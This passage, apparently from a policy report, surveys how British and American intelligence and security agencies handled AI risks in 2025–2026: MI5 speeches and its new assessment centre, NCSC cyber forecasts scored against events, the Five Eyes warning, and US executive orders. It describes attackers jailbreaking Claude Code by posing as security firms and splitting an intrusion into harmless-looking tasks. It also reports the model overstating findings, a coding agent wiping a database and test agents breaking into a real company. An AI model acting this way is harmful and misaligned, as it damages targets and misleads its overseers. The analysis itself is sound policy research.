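Ministers gave similar answers later that month. On 22 January, another peer asked how Britain was preparing for rapidly advancing AI, and Leong again pointed to AISI (Parallel Parliament). Four days later, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government told the Lords that people still dispute what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. It also said that AISI helps to identify emerging risks. MI5 posted other statements by McCallum in December 2025 and March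 2026, but they were about a report on Northern Ireland and a tribunal case.

### McCallum's speech of October 2026

McCallum gave considerably more detail in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, three months after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and said he wanted to talk directly to the British public. In 2025 he had said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he now said "We've caught terrorists" seeking to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, with AI-enabled drones adding "a new twist". Because this claim is about MI5's own cases, it is better evidence of what the agency knows than an example borrowed from an AI company. But in the passage LBC quotes, he doesn't say how many cases there were or how much AI had helped the suspects.

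McCallum attached the "greatest weight" to a misuse that had not yet happened. He feared that AI could change the stakes on existing or even new biological weapons. Answering questions afterwards, he described two separate dangers. If the safeguards in AI models fail, terrorists with little skill might obtain knowledge that many of them have wanted since the September 11 attacks but have found hard to acquire. AI might also generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. McCallum came closer to an analytic judgement than he had in 2025, because he ranked biological misuse above the other dangers. He still gave no probability, and "greatest weight" may reflect how severe an epidemic would be as much as how likely it is.

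*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) cites Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups than about unskilled terrorists. In her view, AI amplifies expertise that people already have, and attackers still face large barriers in practical know-how, materials, equipment and means of delivery. Her view is compatible with McCallum's if he was describing what might follow a failure of safeguards and she was describing the present. The two views would still lead an agency to look in different places, because a foreign state's weapons programme and a lone extremist leave very different traces.

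McCallum then turned to "the potential risks posed by AI itself", or what researchers call the alignment problem. He said that humans have never in their history dealt with an actor that can out-think them. He called this "genuinely novel" and said it deserved the serious attention it was getting, "including in MI5".

This worry differs somewhat from the one McCallum expressed in 2025. A system can escape human oversight without being especially clever, and the coding agent that wiped a production database did not have to outwit anyone. An intelligence superior to our own is closer to what Fairfax and his colleagues had been debating in January. In these remarks, McCallum does not predict that anyone will build such a system or that it would probably do harm. The lack of precedent is a good reason to study the danger, whatever its size.

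### The new assessment centre

The speech also included the news that MI5 had launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) at its headquarters during 2026, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Constantin reports that it draws on experts from AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency, and that MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and for state threats. AITAC writes "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with published research and other available information. McCallum wants these assessments to "separate the bluster from the realities", much as he had warned against hype the year before.

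MI5 launched the centre only in 2026, so any work behind "We're on the case" in October 2025 was probably smaller or less formal. The arrangement also gives AISI's experts a regular way to contribute to intelligence assessments. Before the announcement, outsiders could only guess that the results of AISI's model tests reached MI5's analysts.

Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a Politico Europe report, adds that the centre will help set priorities among AI risks and that the government will decide how to respond.

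A single assessment would help a minister who hears one thing from AISI and another from the police. But experts disagree about whether active loss of control will ever be a significant danger, and if analysts leave the minority view out of the agreed text, ministers may not learn of the disagreement.

AITAC may not cover loss of control at all. According to UA.News, the centre's subjects include terrorism, state threats and biological weapons, all of which are threats from people. The centre will probably also look at AI systems that escape control, because AISI is involved and has whole teams working on the problem. McCallum said that the alignment problem was getting attention in MI5, but he did not say that it was the centre's job.

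Other changes suggest that AI now affects the rest of MI5's work. Specialist teams there study how Britain's adversaries may behave over the next five years, and McCallum said AI's rapid development was shortening those time frames, according to El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language account that also draws on Politico. He saw it as his job to make the service change faster than people usually like. MI5 has also given protecting critical infrastructure and responding to technological threats the same standing as its work on terrorism and hostile states, UA.News reports.

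The centre puts MI5 at the level of resources, though its budget and staff numbers would be better evidence of how seriously the agency takes the subject. McCallum did not put a probability on any catastrophic AI risk in either speech. AITAC's analysts may well do so in their secret assessments. MI5's terrorism centre sets a national threat level, which the government publishes to tell people how likely an attack is. If AITAC set a similar public level for even one AI danger, outsiders could compare its judgement with events.

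The NCSC, another part of British intelligence, already publishes judgements of this sort about cyberattacks. It expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. RUSI, a defence research institute, reports this in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, its account of a speech by the NCSC's head.

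Journalists mostly treated McCallum's 2026 speech as a warning about the misuse of AI. LBC and CNA put biological weapons in their headlines, whereas The Independent's headline the year before had been about out-of-control AI. Reuters did list AI as a threat in its own right, in Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, approved of the new centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), but she discussed AI only as a tool of "bad actors". She thought McCallum had said too little about hate crime, young extremists and algorithms that radicalise people. Readers of such coverage could easily miss that the head of MI5 had named AI itself as a possible danger two years in a row.

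### Comparing countries

Services in other countries also make some of their findings public. In his 2025 speech, McCallum praised his Australian counterpart for exposing Iran's part in a series of antisemitic attacks, and Dutch colleagues for revealing a failed assassination attempt. This report does not establish what the Australian and Dutch services have published about AI, nor what has been published by the services of Canada, the Nordic countries, Germany, France and Russia, or by China's Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and domestic counter-espionage.

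Chinese and Russian statements would need especially careful reading. McCallum remarked in 2025 that intelligence services in authoritarian states never face the kind of public scrutiny that British courts had just given MI5. Such a service can warn about foreign AI to justify tighter control at home, with little risk that a judge or a newspaper will challenge it. American and British agencies have interests too, but a politician such as Senator Warner can publicly accuse them of leaving something out. A Chinese official's warning about losing control of AI would still be worth knowing about, because it would suggest that the concern extends beyond America and its allies.

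The table shows the highest level of response to misuse and loss of control found in speeches and threat reports. A service marked "Not searched" may still have discussed these risks in public.

| Country | Risk named | Source and audience | Level of response shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Misuse in cyberattacks | DNI's testimony to Congress, 2026 | Judgement ("likely", with no period given) |
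| United States | Loss of control | Annual Threat Assessment and DNI's testimony to Congress, 2026 | Mention |
| United Kingdom | Misuse in cyberattacks | Public lecture by the head of the NCSC | Judgement ("likely" by 2028) |
| United Kingdom | Misuse for biological weapons | MI5 speech to the British public, 2026 | Resources, through AITAC |
| United Kingdom | Loss of control | MI5 speeches to an invited audience in 2025 and to the public in 2026 | Mention, and possibly resources through AITAC |
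| Canada and Australia | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Netherlands, Nordic countries, Germany and France | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| China and Russia | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

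## Cyber forecasts that can be checked against events

In January 2024 and May 2025 the NCSC, GCHQ's cyber-defence arm, published forecasts of how AI would change cyberattacks. It gave them end dates and expressed its judgements in terms of likelihood. Its analysts use classified intelligence as well as public material, so checking the forecasts against events is a rare chance to test judgements based partly on secret information. The head of MI5 and the American agencies have put no date or probability on a catastrophe caused by AI, so events can't prove them right or wrong.

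### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) forecast that over the next two years AI would mainly make hackers better at what they already did. It would help most with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or access, and novices would gain most from that help. More advanced uses would require skill, money and good training data, and were unlikely before 2025. The forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" but included no way to recognise one, so a wrong prediction could be excused by claiming that a breakthrough had happened.

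By May 2025 the NCSC's analysts were paying more attention to software flaws. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* describes AI's help in finding and exploiting them as "highly likely" to be the most significant development. The analysts thought it "unlikely to 2027" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks. Skilled attackers would have to remain involved, although they would almost certainly try to automate parts of the work. The analysts also wrote that "Technical surprise is likely", which makes their forecast somewhat harder to prove wrong.

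| Forecast | Published | NCSC's term | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years | 2024 | Almost certain (about 95% or more) | Probably right, but AI's share is unclear |
| More advanced uses of AI arrive before 2025 | 2024 | Unlikely (about 25–35%) | No public sign that they did |
| AI gives minimal or no help with moving through a network after a break-in | 2024 | None | Underestimated AI |
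| Finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's most significant contribution | 2025 | Highly likely (about 80–90%) | Right so far |
| AI improves existing methods of attack and does not create new ones | 2025 | Highly likely (about 80–90%) | Right so far |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | 2025 | Realistic possibility (about 40% to under 50%) | Too vague to score |
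| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 2025 | Unlikely (about 25–35%) | No clear case yet |

The "almost certain" forecast was fairly safe, because all types of attacker were already using AI in January 2024 and the NCSC was mostly predicting that a trend would continue. The forecast is also hard to confirm. The analysts proposed that more frequent, complex and damaging attacks would show that hackers had mastered AI, but such a rise could have other causes. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by a trade association, gives 1,831 reports of attacks in a year, 80 of them nationally significant, but these totals include attacks both with and without AI.

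The forecast about software flaws was the most impressive, because it was specific and came eleven months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. At least one campaign fits the forecast. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a flaw with no available fix.

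The NCSC has also been right so far that AI would improve old methods of attack. In its review of the year to August 2026, the agency said that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. Here the agency is assessing its own forecast, using incident data that outsiders can't examine. Since September it has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers use software that lets a model plan steps, run hacking tools and adapt to the results. These attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, but they are faster, cheaper and more persistent.

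### The espionage campaign of 2025

The forecast about automation had an early test in mid-September 2025, four months after the NCSC published it. Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

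Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

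The campaign looks much like what the NCSC had forecast. The attackers automated many stages with standard hacking tools, and people kept the important decisions. Those decisions may be the hardest to automate, so the figure of 80 to 90 per cent does not mean that the attack was close to fully automated in any useful sense.

The NCSC's forecast was less accurate on lateral movement, the spread from one compromised machine to others on the network. In 2024 it expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in this area over the next two years. Within that period, attackers had Claude test stolen credentials across internal systems and work out which systems each one gave access to. The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only states with enough money, data and expertise would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. The attackers apparently had state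 backing, but they used a commercial product, and Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now attempt something similar.

Most of this account depends on Anthropic's word. The company could see only what happened on its own service, and it used the report to argue that Claude is crucial for cyber defence. It has an interest in making the model look capable, but little interest in showing that spies misused it for real break-ins.

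### Simulated attacks in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

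AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could account for much of the rise from three to six, but the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. AISI separately measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The spring models did better than either trend predicted.

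These ranges are much easier to attack than a well-defended network. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, whereas a real intruder has to get in first. Nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, one detected mistake can lead defenders to disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, which may make the remaining steps impossible. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

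Other tests have been more realistic. A Stanford study cited by RUSI found that an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of authorised test attack on live company networks. AISI has also built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run.

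Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards. But Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could understate the danger to a poorly protected organisation.

### The forecast on fully automated attacks

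No public case clearly meets the NCSC's description of a fully automated, end-to-end, advanced attack. People approved the main stages of the 2025 espionage campaign. The AISI attacks were all simulations, and The Last Ones started after the break-in. British investigators are still examining a November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said it appeared to involve AI tools, but that alone would not make it fully automated.

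The July break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing is harder to classify, because the agents entered a real company's systems with no hostile person directing them. The break-in undermines the idea that an attack needs a skilled human at every important point. However, the NCSC's forecast was about what hostile actors would develop.

The forecast's wording is also ambiguous. If "development" includes a demonstration on a simulated network, Zero Energy comes close to meeting the description. If it means a working attack by a spy or criminal, the forecast has been right so far, judging by the public evidence. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so the forecast period ends in either a few weeks or about a year.

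Even a clear case would not by itself show that the NCSC had been careless. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. With a forecast of 30 per cent, the NCSC would score 0.09 if no such attack occurs and 0.49 if one does, while a forecaster who said 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. A single result would therefore be weak evidence of the agency's skill, which would take many such forecasts to judge.

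So far, real attacks by spies and criminals have been consistent with the forecast, but it is too early for a final judgement. The statement that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" now looks less accurate, because it is about what the technology can do without them, and by December models were compromising a hardened test network unaided. An analyst making a new estimate for the end of 2027 would have good reason to put the probability above 35 per cent.

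In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. This forecast should be easier to check because it names a type of attack, a target and a date, although someone will still have to decide what counts as AI-powered. techUK soon summarised the probability as "likely", which lowers the range from 80–90 per cent to 55–75 per cent. The NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, overstated the probability with a headline saying that the UK was "facing" such attacks within two years.

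### The Five Eyes statement

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement on 22 June 2026. According to the Australian copy, five of the six signatories lead cyber security work inside signals intelligence agencies: the NSA, GCHQ, the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. The sixth was the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body within the Department of Homeland Security.

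They expected frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and fundamentally change both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not specify what would happen within those months. The forecast could mean that such models would exist by then, or that attackers would be using them widely. Later in the statement they said that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, which is a more modest claim about how often companies should review their plans.

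They advised defenders to disconnect systems that do not need outside access, install security updates faster, deal with old, unsupported technology, control who can get into important systems, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws early or notice unusual behaviour.

The signatories did not mention loss of control. They had in mind human attackers with better tools, but only weeks after the statement, agents broke into a real company without an attacker in charge. The signatories cited no incident, test or intelligence to support their timeline, although AISI had published results they could have cited. They used the word "anticipated" for their main forecast, which is not a term on the British or American probability scale.

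Some of these omissions make sense in a three-page appeal meant to persuade executives to spend money and act quickly. But they make the forecast almost impossible to score. The Zero Energy result in December fits it, and so would many weaker results. CISA had offered firmer evidence of concern earlier in June, when it cited AI in cutting the time federal officials have to deal with serious flaws to three days (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*).

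### What the press made of it

The signatories said only that breaches would occur and that preparation could stop them from growing into "major operational and financial crises". Satter's report for Reuters called the statement "light on details", but other coverage described the threat in stronger terms than the signatories had. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber ops in months* credits the Guardian with the claim that models capable of "taking down governments and businesses" were months away. The Guardian seems to have toned this down, since a later copy, Basford Canales' *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, has "devastating new cyber attacks" instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) wrote of AI "capable of crippling governments".

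CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the months to mean the time until powerful hacking models became publicly available. That is a reasonable guess, but the signatories did not make it. Readers who planned around that deadline would be relying on a journalist's interpretation.

Journalists also often misidentified who issued the warning. *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (Davies, 2026) attributed it to "a report by top intelligence agencies", and CyberScoop's headline did much the same. The signatories called themselves the leaders of cyber security agencies. The mistake is understandable, since five of them work within intelligence agencies, but it makes a call for better security sound like an agreed intelligence assessment. CyberScoop's article does note that the statement cites no classified sources.

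### Leading events or following companies

Between May 2025 and June 2026 the official language changed from "unlikely to 2027" to "months". The tone became much more urgent, but the two phrases concern different questions, so this isn't a straightforward reversal. The agencies may have seen the change coming or reacted to AI companies' announcements.

The dates give some support to the view that the agencies followed others' warnings. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, it said it had already argued that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", based on tests in which AI's cyber capabilities doubled in six months. The joint statement came seven months after that disclosure. In the meantime, Anthropic announced Mythos, and *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, offered guidance on the risks of products like it. CyberScoop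 observed that the June statement echoed what many experts had been saying for the past year. Officials also told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies anticipated, which amounts to admitting that the agencies' forecast was wrong.

An agency that relies on a company's claims may also repeat its exaggerations. Sceptics have accused Anthropic of overstating what Mythos can do. The research organisation Epoch AI notes one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

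British officials have the best claim to have led. The NCSC singled out software flaws almost a year before Mythos, and its account of people and machines working together fits the espionage campaign that Anthropic later uncovered. AISI has tracked AI's hacking abilities since 2023 and had reached its faster estimate of progress two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Shortly before the announcement, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also introduced a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders could use such models. AISI is not an intelligence agency, but its tests meant the NCSC did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims.

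The NCSC seems to have anticipated the kind of change before others did, but to have followed others in judging how fast it would happen. The joint statement of June 2026 shows little foresight, because companies and AISI had already published more detailed evidence for the same concern.

Public documents can still be misleading about who first knew of a model's capabilities. According to The Decoder, US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company's staff were working with the NSA. If that is correct, the NSA may have understood what those models could do well before it signed a public warning.

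## What agencies have been ordered and equipped to do

Since June 2026, an order has given the NSA a formal say in which AI models the US government treats as a serious cyber danger. Such orders are usually better evidence than speeches, because outsiders can later ask whether the agency did the job. Since 2024, US presidents have given intelligence agencies a fair amount of work on hacking and espionage, but very little on AI systems that escape control.

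### Biden's memorandum of 2024

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum on AI, an order to the agencies that handle defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Four of its tasks bear on catastrophic risk:

- The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid, classified tests of whether models could assist offensive cyber operations. The work fell to its AI Security Center, which it had founded in 2023.
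- The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had to develop tests for nuclear and radiological dangers.
- The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI, had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.
- ODNI and the National Security Council's staff had 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities did enough to identify foreign threats to American AI.

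In his 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden gave a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute, the work most closely related to loss of control. The institute was to test whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could. The intelligence agencies' tasks concerned misuse, theft and sabotage. A companion document limited the agencies' own use of AI, including for surveillance.

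All three deadlines fell after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the earliest two days later. The institute had by then tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its British counterpart. The NSA's tests were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it finished on time.

It is unclear how much of the memorandum remains in force. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the memorandum was a separate document. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) claims that Trump immediately "eliminated" Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", but it does not name the memorandum. The idea of classified cyber testing by the NSA survived regardless, because Trump later ordered something similar.

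### The AI Action Plan of 2025

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was a list of recommendations, mostly without deadlines. The White House now summarizes it as a call to remove onerous regulations, but it also covered security. The plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, with help from agencies that have the relevant expertise. It also recommended research, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

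One recommendation was that the intelligence agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. This comes close to a collection task on advanced AI. It could cover a foreign laboratory losing control of its own model, but an analyst could also satisfy it by counting China's chips and researchers.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May to watch him sign a nearly identical draft. He cancelled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", referring to people who expect AI to end in disaster. Trump said he did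 not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

The immediate concern was hacking. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The executive order mainly sets up a procedure for the government to examine such models early.

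1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for a model's cyber capabilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to do this and to design the rest of the procedure.
2. A developer volunteers a model for evaluation.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
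4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the reduction as the most significant change in the final version and as a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation.

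Developers can refuse to take part, and Trump ruled out reading the order as authorising compulsory licensing or clearance of models. Mondaq nonetheless suggests that he meant to achieve something similar to government approval through voluntary participation, and a company that depends on federal contracts might find it awkward to decline. The order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could turn such powers against companies in dispute with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

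The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens or deceiving its testers but mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The tests could still produce evidence about loss of control, because an AI system would probably have to break through some security to escape its developer's computers. But the order does not direct the NSA to find out whether a model would try to escape.

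The order also changes who is in charge. In 2024 the civilian institute was the developers' main point of contact and was supposed to lead most testing before release. Under Trump's order, the NSA decides which models qualify, while the Commerce Department is consulted on the procedure through the standards agency that houses CAISI. The NSA knows from its own operations how skilled attackers work, so it is well placed to judge how useful a model would be to them. But because the benchmark and the threshold are secret, outside researchers will not be able to point out if the NSA sets the threshold too high.

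In the same order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and others, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. According to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), he told the budget office to evaluate whether money was available for grants to develop AI tools that detect flaws, and the personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The White House fact sheet gives no funding amount or number of posts.

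Foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also restricted that month, until 30 June. The order probably wasn't the legal basis for this restriction, because participation was voluntary and the agencies still had until August to design the procedure. The NSA would have been an obvious agency to consult about whether foreigners could use the models for hacking, but that doesn't show that anyone consulted it.

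### The bodies that test models

The NSA, CAISI and Britain's AISI can each test frontier models, with different powers and audiences.

| Body | What it tests | Who sees the results | Public information about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Cyber capabilities, using classified tests | Officials with security clearance, and probably the developer | None separate from the NSA's secret budget |
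| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and foreign models | Developers, other agencies and sometimes the public | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024 |
| AISI | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, autonomy and safeguards | Developers, the British government and often the public | The government gave its predecessor £100 million at the start, in 2023 |

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it relies on agreements with them. It depends on other agencies for secret information. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a task force called TRAINS to test AI for national security risks with the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and other parts of government. Such an arrangement lets a nuclear weapons scientist, for instance, check a model's answers against facts that civilian testers aren't allowed to see. It also means the public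 is least likely to learn about the most alarming results.

AISI has had links with GCHQ from the beginning. In 2023, when AISI was still called the Frontier AI Taskforce, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on its advisory board. AISI has since worked with GCHQ's cyber-defence arm on evaluating and using frontier models, and it contributes experts to MI5's new assessment centre. AISI has published the most of the three bodies about systems that might evade human control, so British intelligence has ready access to relevant research even if its own analysts do little.

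The published sums are small compared with the cost of training frontier models, but they are a poor measure of what governments spend on the subject. The United States publishes the total of its national intelligence budget but keeps nearly all of the details secret, so an outsider could not tell whether an NSA team had five people or five hundred.

### The cuts at ODNI

While the NSA was gaining work on AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence, was shrinking. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. She planned to cut the staff by more than 40 per cent within weeks and save over $700 million a year. She said this would remove duplication and political bias, and the announcement was not about AI.

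Several of the affected units nevertheless worked on dangers that AI could increase. Gabbard scaled back or closed the centres for foreign influence, cyber threat intelligence, and for counterproliferation and biosecurity, and moved the functions she considered essential into other parts of the office. Analysts may well have continued to follow biological threats after the move. But an office tends to lose experienced people in a reorganisation this large, and ODNI has published too little for outsiders to judge how many of them worked on such subjects.

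Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that looked decades ahead. ODNI accused it of pursuing a partisan agenda and departing from professional standards. *Global Trends 2040*, the group's 2021 study, listed runaway AI as an existential risk and remains the intelligence community's clearest public reference to the subject. Other analysts can write about the distant future, but they also have to deal with current crises, which is why governments set up separate long-range groups.

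### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton took over this smaller office in August 2026. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton also leads. Five days earlier, six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Accord as a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and outside evaluations.

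Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

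Clayton is the only intelligence official among these people. AFP reports that he has no background in the technology industry, though he helped establish a law firm's cybersecurity practice and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. He has cited the risk-management methods of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for governing AI, and expects rules to develop through dialogue with companies. The comparison is weak because the law requires banks and listed companies to accept audits, while the AI companies can leave the Accord whenever they like.

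Public information about the force's charter comes mainly from the press. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force will review the risks of AI and how companies now report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. It will also recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The review covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, water supplies and biological threats. According to Hindustan Times, the final report is also supposed to address civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation.

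The force held its first official meeting at the White House on 15 October and adopted the charter, which set a 120-day deadline for its report (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, members agreed to commission a separate study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. They also decided on committees for different issues and regular Labor Department reports about AI's effect on jobs, Frudd reports.

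*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on implementing the Accord. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems.

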